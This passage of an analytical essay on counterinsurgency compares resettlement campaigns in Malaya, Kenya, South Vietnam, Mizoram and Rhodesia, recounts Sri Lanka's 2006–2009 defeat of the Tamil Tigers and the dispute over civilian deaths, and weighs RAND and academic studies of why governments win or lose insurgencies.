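| | Malaya | Kenya | South Vietnam | Mizoram | Rhodesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open border | Thailand, far from most supporters | None of use | Laos and Cambodia | East Pakistan, then Burma | Mozambique and Zambia |
| Foreign supplier | None | None | North Vietnam | Pakistan, until 1971 | China and the Soviet bloc |
| Insurgents among the villagers | Many | Many | Many | Many | Many in some districts |
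| Police and administration | Poor at first, later good | Strong but brutal | Weak and divided | Close control, frequent abuses | Capable police, poor villages |
| Political offer | Citizenship and independence | Little until the fighting was nearly over | Very little | Statehood in 1986 | Shared power in 1978, with whites keeping much control |
| Result | Insurgents defeated | Insurgents defeated | Programme collapsed | Settlement after 20 years | Government defeated |

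The wars differ most clearly in how much outside help the insurgents had. Those in Malaya and Kenya had no foreign supplier, and the Thai border was of limited use to the Malayan communists. In the other three wars, the insurgents had a refuge abroad and a foreign backer. A fence round a village cannot stop food and weapons from crossing a border. But five wars are too few to separate the effect of the border from that of the supplier, and the Mizo rebels fought on for fifteen years after Pakistan could no longer help them. Outside help also doesn't explain why so many South Vietnamese left the hamlets within weeks of a coup in Saigon.

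Supporters of the Malayan communists and the Mau Mau moved into the new villages with everyone else, so the presence of insurgents there does not explain why resettlement worked in some countries and failed in others. Whether the police could find them afterwards mattered more. South Vietnam's programme probably failed for lack of good policing, although good policing was not enough in Rhodesia. The speed of resettlement mattered because the police had to keep up with it. Kenya's government moved people very quickly, but it had enough policemen and armed Kikuyu loyalists to control the villages it built.

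Guerrillas could be defeated without a political offer, as in Kenya, though an offer helped in Malaya and ended the Mizo war. Rhodesia's offer failed because the guerrillas were fighting for full majority rule and had good reason to expect it. Diem, in South Vietnam, had even less to offer. His brother talked of a social revolution, but peasants mostly saw forced labour and officials who did not pay them.

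Resettlement succeeded only when the insurgents were isolated and the government could control the new villages, and even then it caused great suffering.

### Did the size of the stakes decide these wars?

Resettlement takes years to work, so the stronger side must also be willing to continue. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, argues that a foreign power often isn't, because it has less at stake than the insurgents. The insurgents are fighting an occupier and treat the war as total. They cannot invade the occupier's homeland, so for the foreign power the war is limited and competes with its government's other priorities. Even at their peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam were only about 0.27 per cent of the US population.

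As the war drags on, taxes and casualties rise, and people at home start to question its purpose and morality. The resulting quarrel adds to the strain of the war. Mack thought this would happen in a dictatorship too, though mainly within the ruling group. He pointed to divisions in Portugal over its wars in Africa. Portuguese officers overthrew their government in April 1974, after he had finished the main text of his article.

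Malaya is a difficult case for Mack's theory because Britain kept fighting until the Malayan government could take over, even though Britain's survival was never at risk. Mack mentions the war as an exception because the insurgents, who were mostly Chinese, could not unite the country against the British. That only partly explains the outcome. Mack's theory also requires insurgents to keep inflicting losses, but attacks in Malaya fell sharply after 1951, and local revenue covered most of the war's cost. Britain had also promised independence, so it could leave without handing power to the communists. Limited stakes make a foreign power more likely to quit, but it may still continue a war that it is winning at little expense.

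Mack explicitly assumes that the insurgents survive and asks how they then win. His main examples are wars in which they did survive, so these examples cannot show how often a power with limited stakes loses. The Malayan method was meant to stop the insurgents from surviving.

Mack excluded white settler governments from his theory because they were fighting for their own survival, and he expected them to be harder to beat than a distant empire. Rhodesia's rulers fought hard but had lost power by 1980, so high stakes were not enough to save them. Whites made up less than 5 per cent of the population, and by the end of the war the government was calling up men in their fifties. It also depended on South Africa for fuel and weapons, and in 1976 South Africa pressed it to accept majority rule. Mack had suggested that outside pressure matters more when a government needs outside help to fight.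 Many of the government's supporters also had less at stake than its rulers, because they could emigrate if it fell. Thousands of white Rhodesians were leaving every year before the war ended.

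## Sri Lanka, 2006–2009: sea blockade, a larger army and total victory

Unlike Rhodesia's rulers, Sri Lanka's government had the support of the Sinhalese, who make up about three-quarters of the population. It still fought the Tamil Tigers for 23 years without defeating them. It went back to war in the summer of 2006, and by 19 May 2009 it had killed their leader and taken all their territory. It did not build guarded villages like those in Malaya or make the Tamils a comparable political offer. Thousands of civilians died in the last five months of the war, possibly as many as 40,000.

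### Why the earlier campaigns failed

The Tigers, formally the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, wanted a separate state in the north and east, where most Sri Lankan Tamils lived. Thuppahi's *How Sri Lanka triumphed in Eelam War IV* (2016) traces the war to four events. A 1956 law made Sinhala the only official language, and the 1972 constitution gave Buddhism, the religion of most Sinhalese, the foremost place. In the 1977 election, the main Tamil party won the north on a promise of independence. In July 1983, the Tigers killed 13 soldiers, and Sinhalese mobs then attacked Tamils across the country. RAND puts the Tamil dead at more than 300, and some estimates are several times higher. Tens of thousands of Tamils fled to India, and others went to Britain, Canada and Australia, where many later gave money to the Tigers.

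Velupillai Prabhakaran, who led the Tigers from the 1970s until his death, destroyed or absorbed the rival Tamil groups. His fighters ambushed soldiers, massacred Sinhalese and Muslim villagers, and became notorious for suicide bombing.

India's intelligence service armed the Tigers until 1987. That July India more or less changed sides, sending a peacekeeping force under an agreement that required the Tigers to disarm. The Tigers handed in mostly outdated weapons and kept the good ones. Indian troops drove them out of Jaffna, the main northern city, but the Tigers carried on as guerrillas in the countryside. Sri Lanka's president, Ranasinghe Premadasa, wanted the Indians gone so badly that his government supplied the Tigers with arms. India withdrew in March 1990 after losing more than 1,200 soldiers. A year later a suicide bomber killed Rajiv Gandhi, the former prime minister who had sent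 the force.

The Sri Lankan army did better only briefly. In September 1993 it destroyed 120 of the Tigers' boats on the Jaffna lagoon, then went back to its base. It captured Jaffna city in 1995, but in July 1996 the Tigers overran the army base at Mullaitivu, killed about 1,200 soldiers and took its artillery. In April 2000 they captured Elephant Pass, the strip of land that joins the Jaffna peninsula to the rest of the island. Norway brokered a ceasefire in 2002.

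For most of these years the government fought to bring the Tigers to the negotiating table. According to The Diplomat's *How Sri Lanka Won the War* (2015), the Tigers joined talks five times, and each time the talks collapsed and left them apparently stronger. A.S. Kalkat, a retired general who had commanded the Indian force, said in 2006 that the Sri Lankan army could not win. The Tigers fought far more pitched battles than Mao would have advised, but they benefited from the weakness that protracted strategies usually exploit, which was that the other side sooner or later stopped fighting.

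### What had changed by 2006

In March 2004 the Tigers' eastern commander, Vinayagamoorthy Muralitharan, known as Colonel Karuna, broke with Prabhakaran. RAND says that 500 to 600 fighters changed sides with him, while the UN's experts put his force at about 5,000. These figures may count different things. When Prabhakaran attacked him that April, Karuna sent most of his people home, so the Tigers lost many more fighters than the government gained. Those who stayed with Karuna knew the Tigers' camps and habits, as the Boer joiners had known the commandos'. In 2006 they killed 82 Tigers and lost 27 of their own. Human rights groups accused them of abducting boys to fill their ranks.

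Foreign bans also hurt the Tigers' income, but probably gradually, because the group also ran businesses, smuggled goods and taxed the people under its control. The United States had banned the Tigers in 1997, and Canada and the European Union had followed by the middle of 2006. Smith (2010), an American army major, calls the Canadian ban the most decisive in *Understanding Sri Lanka's Defeat of the Tamil Tigers*, because supporters there had been sending about $12 million a year. He believes the Tigers lost nearly all their Western funding in a very short time. That seems too quick, because Ethirajan (2009), in the BBC report *How Sri Lanka's military won*, recalls that they still had plenty of resources coming in at the start of the campaign.

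The tsunami of December 2004 devastated the coast the Tamil Tigers held. The government agreed to share relief aid with them, but a court blocked the agreement.

In November 2005 Mahinda Rajapaksa became president on a promise to crush the Tigers. He won by fewer than 200,000 votes, after the Tigers had kept most Tamils in the north from voting. Those Tamils would probably have preferred his opponent, who had negotiated the ceasefire, so Prabhakaran helped to elect the president who later defeated him. He may have expected a hardliner to discredit the government abroad, or to bring on a war he thought he could win.

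Rajapaksa made his brother Gotabaya, a former army officer, defence secretary. Gotabaya said he needed three years to beat the Tigers, who at the time controlled nearly a third of the country and had heavy weapons, a small navy and a few light aircraft. Ethirajan writes that few people believed him.

### A larger army, used differently

In July 2006 the Tigers cut off the water to farmland around Mavil Aru, in the east. The air force bombed their camps nearby, and the war resumed. With Karuna's help, the army had taken all of the east by July 2007. The government formally ended the ceasefire in January 2008, when its troops were already attacking in the north.

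Smith reports that the army grew by 70 per cent between 2005 and 2008, adding nearly 3,000 soldiers a month, while the military budget rose by 40 per cent. The defence budget for 2008 was about 166 billion rupees, or $1.5 billion, compared with $880 million ten years earlier. Gotabaya Rajapaksa later said that the number of battalions had risen from 149 to 284. The larger army could garrison the places it captured and keep advancing, which it had rarely managed in the 1990s.

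Earlier offensives had followed the main roads, where the Tigers could lay mines and shell the columns. The army commander, Sarath Fonseka, now relied on teams of about eight men who could live in the jungle for days, find Tiger positions and direct artillery onto them. Other patrols went far behind the front to kill commanders. Facts and Details' *How Sri Lanka Won the War Against the Tamil Tigers* quotes Jeremy Page of The Times, who noticed that the two sides had swapped methods, with government soldiers slipping through the forest in small groups while the Tigers defended territory like a regular army.

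The army also attacked in several places at once. One division pushed towards Kilinochchi, the Tigers' administrative capital, another went up the west coast, and a third came from the south-east towards Mullaitivu. More troops threatened the Tigers from Jaffna. Prabhakaran had often beaten single offensives by moving his best units to meet them, but now he had to take troops from one front to hold another. By November 2008 the army held the west coast, which faces India across a narrow strait and which smugglers had used since the 1970s.

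The Tigers replaced many of their losses by conscription, taking at least one member from each family and sometimes children. The new fighters had little training.

### Sinking the floating warehouses

The Tigers bought artillery shells, mortars and explosives abroad and stored them on old freighters, which waited in international waters hundreds of miles from Sri Lanka. Trawlers and fast boats met the freighters there and carried the cargo to the northern coast a little at a time. The freighters were hard to find so far from land, and losing one small boat did the Tigers little harm.

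For years the navy mostly chased the small boats, often badly. The Sea Tigers, the group's naval arm, attacked the navy's patrol craft in swarms that included suicide boats, and by the end of 1993 nearly a third of the navy had been lost. Between 2002 and 2006 the navy copied the swarm tactic. According to Smith, it acquired hundreds of boats 14 or 17 metres long to operate alongside its larger Israeli-built attack craft and overwhelm the Sea Tigers with numbers.

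The navy then attacked the freighters. By its own account, it sank eight of them between September 2006 and October 2007, including three in one operation in September 2007. It sank the last few well over a thousand miles from Sri Lanka, some of them closer to Indonesia or Australia. The navy had no ships designed for such distances, so it sent ageing patrol vessels and used merchant ships to refuel them. The United States and India reportedly helped it find the freighters.

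The sinkings were probably the most useful thing the government did before the final offensive. The Tigers could replace lost fighters through conscription, but nobody in their territory could manufacture artillery shells. In the earlier wars they had recovered from defeats by bringing in new weapons or capturing them, and by 2008 both had become much harder. But they still had large stocks ashore, and the army needed another fifteen months of heavy fighting to reach Kilinochchi.

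### Help from abroad

Sri Lanka had long depended on aid from Western countries and Japan, and Western governments wanted it to respect human rights in return. Smith reports that from 2005 China provided about $1 billion a year in military and financial assistance. Much of that money paid for ports and other construction rather than the war, but it still made Western conditions easier to refuse. China also kept resolutions critical of Sri Lanka off the UN Security Council's agenda.

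India could have stopped the campaign, as it had stopped an earlier one in 1987. The Indian state of Tamil Nadu had 60 million Tamils, but the Tigers had lost much of the sympathy they once had there by murdering Rajiv Gandhi. The Rajapaksas kept Indian officials informed throughout. Smith quotes eight principles that the Indian writer V.K. Shashikumar drew from the victory, and keeping India informed was one of them. Others were political will, no ceasefire, no negotiations, control of the media, and "go to hell", by which he meant ignoring critics at home and abroad.

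### The last five months

The army took Kilinochchi on 2 January 2009 and Mullaitivu later that month. The Tigers retreated towards the north-east coast and took the civilian population of roughly 300,000 with them. They needed these civilians as labourers and recruits, and because a crowd of refugees might make the army hold its fire or lead foreign governments to demand a ceasefire.

The government declared three "no-fire zones" in turn, each smaller than the last. It told civilians to gather in each one and then shelled it. Shells also struck hospitals, including the one at Puthukkudiyiruppu, whose position the army knew. The Tigers fired guns from among the civilians and shot people who tried to leave.

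The government had ordered UN staff out of the area in September 2008. It let in some food and medicine, but much less than people needed, and it publicly claimed that far fewer civilians were there than UN workers estimated. The Red Cross evacuated some of the wounded by sea. Officials kept independent journalists away from the front. In January 2009, gunmen in Colombo murdered Lasantha Wickrematunge, a newspaper editor who had criticised the war.

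On 20 April soldiers broke through an earth wall around the second zone, and about 100,000 people escaped over the next few days. The Tigers' remaining fighters held a strip of beach and lagoon until mid-May. On 17 May their spokesman abroad conceded defeat. Soldiers killed Prabhakaran near the Nandikadal lagoon on the 18th, and President Rajapaksa announced victory the next day. Photographs and phone videos that soldiers seem to have kept as souvenirs show prisoners being executed.

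The defence ministry reported 6,261 members of the security forces killed and nearly 30,000 wounded since August 2006. It claimed that they had killed about 22,000 Tigers. That is more than many estimates of the Tigers' strength when the campaign began, so the ministry must have counted many conscripts or civilians, or exaggerated the total.

### The dispute over the dead

In June 2010 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed a Panel of Experts to advise him on accountability for the final phase of the war. Its three members collected information from many sources and judged which allegations were credible, but carried out no investigation of their own (Hensman, 2011, *The UN Report on Accountability in Sri Lanka*). They found it credible that government shelling had caused most of the civilian deaths and that the government had withheld aid. They also found credible evidence that the Tigers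 had used civilians as a human buffer, conscripted children and killed people who fled. They did not rule out a death toll as high as 40,000.

| Where the estimate comes from | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN figure that Smith cites | 7,000 | Civilians, January to May 2009 |
| Government figure that Pinney cites | 9,000 | People killed in the final phase |
| Lionel Beehner, whom Farley quotes | Up to 20,000 | Civilians in the final campaign |
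| UN Panel of Experts | Up to 40,000 | Civilians in the final phase |

The government rejected the Panel's report. During the fighting, it had said its policy was to cause no civilian casualties. After the Sri Lankan press leaked the report in April 2011, millions signed a petition against it, according to IDSA's *UN Panel Report on Accountability in Sri Lanka*, and almost every Sinhalese party condemned it. A note to the Japanese translation by IDE-JETRO, a research institute on developing economies, suggests that the government objected most to the prospect of international hearings, because it wanted to get on with economic development.

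Pinney, in *Can the Sri Lanka Army be Described as a Counterinsurgency Force?*, compares the government's later figure of 9,000 deaths with the Panel's 40,000, and the difference is still unresolved. Smith thought 7,000 was near the top of the range, but he was writing before the Panel reported, and the UN staff who produced that figure could count only deaths they could confirm. The Panel's figure is an upper limit based on incomplete evidence. The government is right that nobody has proved it, but the government had removed most of the people who could have kept a better count.

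Later UN inquiries have added evidence without settling the total. In 2015 an investigation by the UN human rights office found reason to believe that both sides had committed war crimes. In 2021 the Human Rights Council set up a project to collect and preserve evidence for future trials, which it extended in 2022 and 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In January 2026 the human rights office reported on sexual violence by the security forces, mostly against Tamils in detention. It found a "deliberate, widespread, and systemic pattern" whose victims were as likely to be men as women (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *Sri Lanka*, 2026). Survivors still have neither justice nor compensation, according to Mishra's *A torture that never stops* (2026), written for the UN's news service.

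On 26 November 2026 the same office called on Sri Lanka to admit and apologise for attacks on medical and aid workers. Its examples included the shelling of Puthukkudiyiruppu hospital and the murder of 17 employees of the charity Action contre la Faim at Muttur in 2006. In Lanka Newspapers' *UN Human Rights Office Issues Report Urging Sri Lanka to Acknowledge* (2026), the law professor Prathibha Mahanama Hewa objected that the UN had not asked for the government's side first and that no one had tested the evidence at a hearing. His objection to the procedure is fair, but the government has rejected the UN's evidence project, and the Sri Lankan commissions that could have held such hearings have led to no prosecutions.

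### Hashim and Smith on why the Tigers lost

Many observers in 2009 thought the explanation for the victory was simple. Farley (2010), in *How Did the Sri Lankan Government Beat the LTTE?*, quotes the writer Lionel Beehner, who credited "brute military force" rather than political dialogue or control of the population. Some Americans then wondered whether their own army was being too gentle in Afghanistan.

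Niel Smith wrote his article to answer them. He points out that both sides had been brutal since the 1980s, so brutality cannot explain why the government won in 2009 after failing before. He argues that the Tigers lost because of several blows between 2001 and 2006: Karuna's defection, the loss of money from abroad, the tsunami, the improvement of the army and navy, and Chinese support for the government. By 2009, he writes, the Tigers were far weaker than they had been.

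The political scientist Ahmed Hashim puts more weight on Prabhakaran's mistakes. *When Counterinsurgency Wins* (Chadha, 2015), a review of Hashim's book of the same name, summarises his case. Prabhakaran kept every decision to himself and was a poor strategist. He had Rajiv Gandhi killed, refused autonomy short of independence, neglected his political wing, and failed to notice how far the attacks of September 2001 had hardened foreign governments against groups like his. Hashim also thinks the army had become better trained and more motivated than the Tigers. An officer described the army's method to him as "kill, hold, build", a harsher version of the usual "clear, hold, build". It put killing as many Tigers as possible in every encounter ahead of winning over the people around them.

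The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Smith's argument about brutality is sound but incomplete, because the government used more force in 2009, firing more guns at a far more crowded target, and no longer stopped when foreigners complained. He also makes the Tigers sound weaker than they were, since they held out for nearly three years and killed more than 6,000 soldiers and police. Hashim better explains why the Tigers had so few friends left by 2006. Much of that isolation was Prabhakaran's own doing. Karuna's defection and the bans would not have been enough without an army able to exploit them. The Australian army's *Strategy and Adaptation* stresses this point and the government's success in matching its diplomacy to its military plans.

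### Did this defeat a strategy of waiting?

By 2006 the Tigers had courts, police and tax collectors, and they defended a front line. Ford, who studied the war at the US Air War College, describes them as an insurgency that had matured into a conventional force. Pinney asks whether an army fighting such an enemy was doing counterinsurgency at all. RAND counts the switch to conventional fighting among the main causes of the Tigers' defeat and links it to Karuna's departure. But the Tigers had fought large set-piece battles since 1991, so his departure can at most have made them rely more on conventional fighting.

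This makes Sri Lanka a poor guide to defeating guerrillas who live among civilians. The hardest task in Malaya was finding the enemy, whereas in northern Sri Lanka everybody knew roughly where the Tigers were, and the difficulty was breaking through their defences.

The campaign is more informative about the later part of a protracted strategy. The Tigers had survived for so long because they could always count on a ceasefire to give them time to train and rearm, and their supplies came in by sea. The navy had already closed that supply route by the time Western governments pleaded with the Rajapaksas to stop in April and May 2009, and the Rajapaksas refused. Prabhakaran seems to have been waiting for another foreign intervention until the end.

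Chadha thinks the Tigers should have returned to guerrilla warfare until time and casualties had evened the odds. They had done this against the Indians after 1987 and again when they lost Jaffna in 1995. It would have been harder in 2008, because Karuna's men and the army held the east, Tamil Nadu was no longer a safe refuge, and the army now had enough soldiers to stay in the villages it took. Small groups could still have slipped away, and some would have survived. Prabhakaran chose to make a stand at Kilinochchi instead. RAND cites a study by Albert Wesley Harris, who concluded that the Tigers knowingly risked losing the whole war for a chance to turn it around.

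### The Tamils after the war

The government interned about 280,000 Tamils who had come out of the war zone, most of them in a large camp called Menik Farm. It said it had to find the Tigers hiding among them, and it did not let most of the detainees leave until the end of 2009 or later.

Hashim calls the outcome the first counterinsurgency victory of the century. Two Indian reviewers of his book dislike the word "victory". Ahmed, in *Conflict Resolution As Janus-faced?*, considers the idea of victory in such wars a mistake typical of American strategists. Chadha objects that insurgencies have political causes and that, since the government had not dealt with the Tamils' grievances, the quiet after 2009 might be only a pause. Hashim himself criticised the government for celebrating too early and neglecting the Tamils.

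Nobody has revived the war for a separate state in the seventeen years since it ended. In the parliamentary election of November 2024, the party of President Anura Kumara Dissanayake, who is Sinhalese, won more seats in Jaffna district than any Tamil party. That is hard to reconcile with a population waiting to rebel, although people who have lost so much may be unwilling to risk another war.

The grievances have outlasted the Tigers. Tamil has been an official language since the late 1980s, and the provinces are supposed to have elected councils, but the councils' terms had all run out by 2019 and no government had called new elections by the end of 2025. Dissanayake took office promising justice for wartime crimes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Finds Little Progress on Justice in Sri Lanka* (2026), the UN's human rights chief credits his government with progress in a few important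 cases but finds no accountability for the crimes both sides committed in the war. The police still use the Prevention of Terrorism Act against activists and the families of the missing. At Chemmani, near Jaffna, investigators have dug up the remains of 582 people from a mass grave, and Human Rights Watch reported in September 2026 that there was no apparent progress in identifying them.

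## What studies of many insurgencies show

The governments in South Africa, the Philippines, Malaya and Sri Lanka all won, so their campaigns alone cannot show why governments win. Governments that lost may have done the same things. RAND researchers compared 30 wars and found that 18 of the 22 losing governments had used both collective punishment and increasingly harsh repression. Turkey also used both when it beat Kurdish insurgents in the 1990s, as did Croatia when it beat Serb separatists in 1995. Studying only those two of the 30 wars would make repression look like a winning method.

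In all four victories, the stronger side had far more soldiers, the insurgents had no reliable foreign patron by the end, and the government kept fighting for years. These wars alone don't show which of the three mattered most. The failed attempts to copy the Malayan method help, but they are mainly tests of resettlement. To compare wins and losses more widely, researchers have scored dozens of wars on the same list of questions.

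### Thirty wars

For RAND's *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010), Christopher Paul, Colin Clarke and Beth Grill studied 30 insurgencies that began and ended between 1978 and 2008. They counted each mixed result as a win for the side that did better, and on that basis governments won eight and lost 22. The researchers divided each war into phases and scored 76 factors, such as whether the government resettled civilians, as present or absent in each phase. They then grouped the factors into 20 approaches and compared how often winners and losers had used each one in the phase that decided the war.

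| Approach in the decisive phase | Winners using it (of 8) | Losers using it (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting tangible support | 8 | 0 |
| Reducing help from across the border | 8 | 1 |
| Adapting to the insurgents' changes | 8 | 6 |
| Keeping the government legitimate | 7 | 3 |
| Economic development | 4 | 0 |
| Resettlement | 1 | 8 |
| Collective punishment with growing repression | 2 | 18 |

Cutting the insurgents' tangible support was the only approach that, by itself, separated every win from every loss. Each winner had reduced at least three of the ten forms of support that Paul and his colleagues tracked, and no loser had reduced more than two. But fifteen combinations of other approaches fitted the results equally well, such as good public communication together with less help for the insurgents from across the border. The winners had done so many things right at once that the researchers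 could not tell which mattered most.

### What every winner did

RAND's *Paths to Victory* added 41 wars going back to 1944, for a total of 71. Its main comparisons leave out 12 wars, one because its result was unclear and the rest because the researchers thought the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided the outcome. Governments won 28 of the remaining 59.

All 28 governments that won substantially reduced the insurgents' tangible support, showed that they were committed to winning, and adapted when the insurgents changed their methods. No government that lost did all three. Governments lost all 17 wars in which they or their forces lacked commitment.

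Governments could recover from a bad start. In the wars they eventually won, insurgents had the upper hand in 32 of the 58 earlier phases. The government's setbacks in the Philippines before Magsaysay and in Malaya before Briggs were therefore fairly typical of wars that governments won.

RAND also found that no government won until its forces were strong enough to make the insurgents fight as guerrillas. Sri Lanka doesn't fit this finding well, because the Tigers defended a front line almost to the end.

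Governments won about as often with foreign troops as without them. In The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013), Paul reported that governments won 14 of the 28 wars in which foreign forces fought for them. By subtraction, they won 14 of the other 31. Large foreign ground forces did about as well as smaller missions of advisers, special forces and aircraft. But no local government that lacked commitment won, however much foreign help it received.

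### Scoring wars after they end

*How Insurgencies End*, by Connable and Libicki, covers 89 wars. They started with a list of 127 by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, dropped some wars and added newer ones. They counted 28 government victories, 26 insurgent victories, 19 mixed results and 16 wars that were still going on. In 2006, RAND analysts answered two sets of questions about the wars.

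The three studies are not independent. Paul's team drew its wars from a list that Libicki supplied, and its 71 wars include the original 30. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from three unrelated teams.

Analysts who score a finished war know who won, so they may be more likely to call an army adaptable if its government won. One safeguard is to have a second person score each war separately, but Paul and his colleagues lacked the resources to do this in 2010. They admitted that they were not experts on most of the 30 wars and that some of their scores were probably wrong.

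The study also set its cut-offs after the results were known. A government counted as communicating well if it met at least two of seven tests, because two best separated winners from losers. With a cut-off of four, only half of the winners would have passed. With 76 factors and only 30 wars, some patterns may also be due to chance.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. An army that captures a valley may deprive the insurgents of recruits, food and shelter. The loss of supplies may then be as much a result of the army's success as a cause of it. RAND acknowledges the objection that some of its arguments amount to "You win because you are winning". It replies that there are good reasons to expect these practices to help, even though it cannot measure how much each one contributed.

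The 2013 study scored each war by subtracting the number of bad practices from the number of good ones. Every winner scored at least 2 and every loser scored −1 or lower. This result is weakened by the fact that RAND had changed the list since 2010, dropping one bad practice (resettlement) and two good ones (air superiority and partial democracy). The finding about supplies is more convincing because it barely changed when RAND added 29 wars to the main comparison. All the winners had still cut the insurgents' supplies, though two losers now had too.

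Afghanistan was a harder test because the war was still going on when experts scored it. RAND's *Counterinsurgency Scorecard* placed its score in the middle of the historical range in early 2011 and among those of past winners by early 2013. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. The total score was a poor forecast, although foreign troops had left by then and RAND had warned that conditions might change during the handover. RAND had also warned that the Taliban were still getting supplies and that the Afghan government needed to show more commitment. Those two factors turned out to be a better guide than the total score, but one war is not enough to show that they would predict the outcome of another.

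### Why weaker sides began to win more often

Two well-known studies address why strong states have lost a growing share of these wars. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) covers conflicts since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other, by a measure that combines population and armed forces. The weaker side won about 12 per cent of these conflicts in the first half of the nineteenth century and 55 per cent in the second half of the twentieth.

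Arreguín-Toft argues that the result depends on how the two sides' strategies match. Each side can fight its enemy's forces directly or take an indirect approach. The weaker side's indirect approach is guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, which means systematically harming civilians and breaking the laws of war in other ways. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the time when both sides chose the same kind of approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of the time when they chose different kinds. When a conventional army chases guerrillas, this mismatch gives the guerrillas time to wear down their enemy's political will, as Mack had described.

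This fits the failed sweeps in the Philippines and Malaya. But reducing a long war to one strategy on each side omits important differences. For example, Magsaysay's army and the constabulary before it both attacked guerrillas but treated villagers very differently. The theory also largely leaves out foreign weapons and sanctuaries, which can keep guerrillas going whatever their enemy does.

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) compares 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and finds that governments whose armies relied more on vehicles were more likely to lose. They attribute this to modern armies' separation from local people. Nineteenth-century soldiers took much of their food from the countryside and had to deal with the people who lived there. Modern soldiers bring their supplies with them and can drive past villages without learning who the insurgents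 are, so they are more likely to punish the wrong people.

"Rage Against the Machines" also compares two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne patrolled Mosul largely on foot, while the more mechanised 4th Infantry Division operated around Tikrit. The 101st was better at gathering information and using force selectively. But Tikrit was Saddam Hussein's home area, so the two divisions did not face the same task.

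The historical comparison is similarly hard to interpret, because armies acquired vehicles during the same century in which nationalism spread and foreign states began arming insurgents on a large scale. Lyall and Wilson controlled for foreign support, but the spread of nationalism is much harder to measure. Their explanation still fits the Philippines and Sri Lanka, where the armies did better once they relied on small patrols.

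Lyall and Wilson also found that foreign occupiers were more likely to lose. This need not contradict the 14 wins in 28 wars that Paul reported, because helping a local government is different from occupying a country, and RAND's main comparisons left out most of the colonial wars.

### Do supplies matter more than approval?

In most wars, the side with the advantage in supplies also had more popular support. The 17 exceptions are more useful for comparing the two factors. In 14 of them, the government cut the insurgents' supplies but did not have majority support, and it won 12. In the other three, most people supported the government but the insurgents kept their supplies, and the government lost all three. The remaining figures in the table below come from subtracting these cases from RAND's totals.

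| | Most people supported the government | The government lacked majority support |
|---|---|---|
| Government cut insurgents' supplies | Won 16 of 16 | Won 12 of 14 |
| Insurgents kept their supplies | Won 0 of 3 | Won 0 of 26 |

Whether a government cut the insurgents' supplies clearly separates winners from losers better than its approval does. But the only two governments that cut supplies and still lost lacked majority support, which suggests that approval helped too, though two wars are far too few to show how much. Approval may also affect supplies, because villagers who like the government are more likely to tell it where the insurgents store their rice.

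RAND's 2010 study names the three wars that popular governments lost, in Moldova, Rwanda and Tajikistan. In all three, the insurgents got most of their supplies from supporters outside the country, so winning over more villagers would not have reduced those supplies.

Connable and Libicki's evidence on foreign sponsors supports the same conclusion. In *How Insurgencies End*, insurgents with a state sponsor won about two wars for every one they lost, but when the sponsor withdrew completely, they won one for every four they lost. These ratios leave out mixed results and unfinished wars. Connable and Libicki treated differences of less than about 20 per cent as possibly due to chance, and this one is much larger.

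Cause and effect are also easier to tell apart in the evidence on sponsors, because a foreign state may withdraw for reasons unrelated to how the war is going. Yugoslavia stopped helping the Greek communists after its leader, Tito, quarrelled with Stalin, and the communists lost in 1949. But some sponsors presumably leave because they can see their side is losing.

Unreliable foreign support could hurt insurgents nearly as much as losing it. In Angola, more than a dozen countries helped the insurgent movement UNITA, but none did so consistently. A rival movement, the MPLA, had steadier help and overtook UNITA.

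RAND found that sanctuary helped insurgents win, but only when the host offered it willingly. Connable and Libicki thought a sanctuary inside the country might be just as valuable as one offered by a foreign state. A government that closes its border may therefore still have to clear insurgents from refuges at home.

### Does brutality help?

RAND classed 44 of its 59 main cases as "iron fist" campaigns, in which the government concentrated almost entirely on eliminating the insurgents. Governments won 32 per cent of these. They won 73 per cent of the other 15, in which they also gave serious attention to the reasons people rebelled. These percentages imply 25 victories, but the study's total is 28. If the 73 per cent is right, the iron-fist figure should be about 39 per cent, which is still much lower.

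Most of these "iron fist" campaigns involved atrocities, but the term does not simply mean brutal. A narrower test is whether governments combined collective punishment with growing repression. Of the 33 that did, 23 lost. By subtraction, 18 of the 26 that did not won.

In 14 of the 22 wars that governments lost in the 2010 study, a repressive campaign had given the government the upper hand at some point, so officials who judged repression by its early results would have kept using it. But these comparisons may make repression look worse than it is, since governments facing the strongest insurgencies may be the most likely to use it.

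Arreguín-Toft concludes instead that barbarism should usually defeat guerrillas, because his theory treats it as a matched strategy against them. Like Downes, he uses the South African War as one of his main examples. But his category of barbarism includes both burning crops, which deprives guerrillas of food, and shooting prisoners, which does not. The Soviet army used extreme violence against Afghan civilians in the 1980s and still failed, because the insurgents had a refuge in Pakistan and a steady flow of foreign weapons. Arreguín-Toft also warns that barbarism can win a war and still ruin the peace that follows.

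Yuri Zhukov's *Population Resettlement in War* (2015) uses declassified Soviet records to examine whether removing civilians reduces insurgent violence. In western Ukraine, where nationalist insurgents fought the Soviet state in the 1940s and early 1950s, rebel violence fell after such removals. Zhukov argues that governments remove civilians when they cannot tell which ones support the insurgents. Removal cuts off the insurgents' supplies even if the police don't know who provides them.

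Local records like these allow a closer comparison than a yes-or-no score for a whole war. But the Soviet state could deport families thousands of miles away and did not have to win an election or leave. Fewer attacks in one district may also mean that the fighters went elsewhere. RAND's results for whole wars are much less encouraging. In the 2010 study, only one of the nine governments that resettled civilians won, and the larger 2013 study found only minimal support for the method. Both results are compatible with Zhukov's if resettlement reduces attacks but rarely wins a war by itself, as the failed attempts to copy the Malayan method suggest.

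Jacqueline Hazelton's *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021) makes the most direct case against the view that reform defeats insurgents. She studied campaigns that Western governments often cite as models of good governance, including those in Malaya, the Philippines, Greece, Oman and El Salvador. She found that the governments delivered much less reform than their admirers claim, and won by making deals with powerful people such as politicians and local strongmen, using force against the insurgents, and coercing civilians to cut off supplies. The deals brought in soldiers and information that the government could not have got alone.

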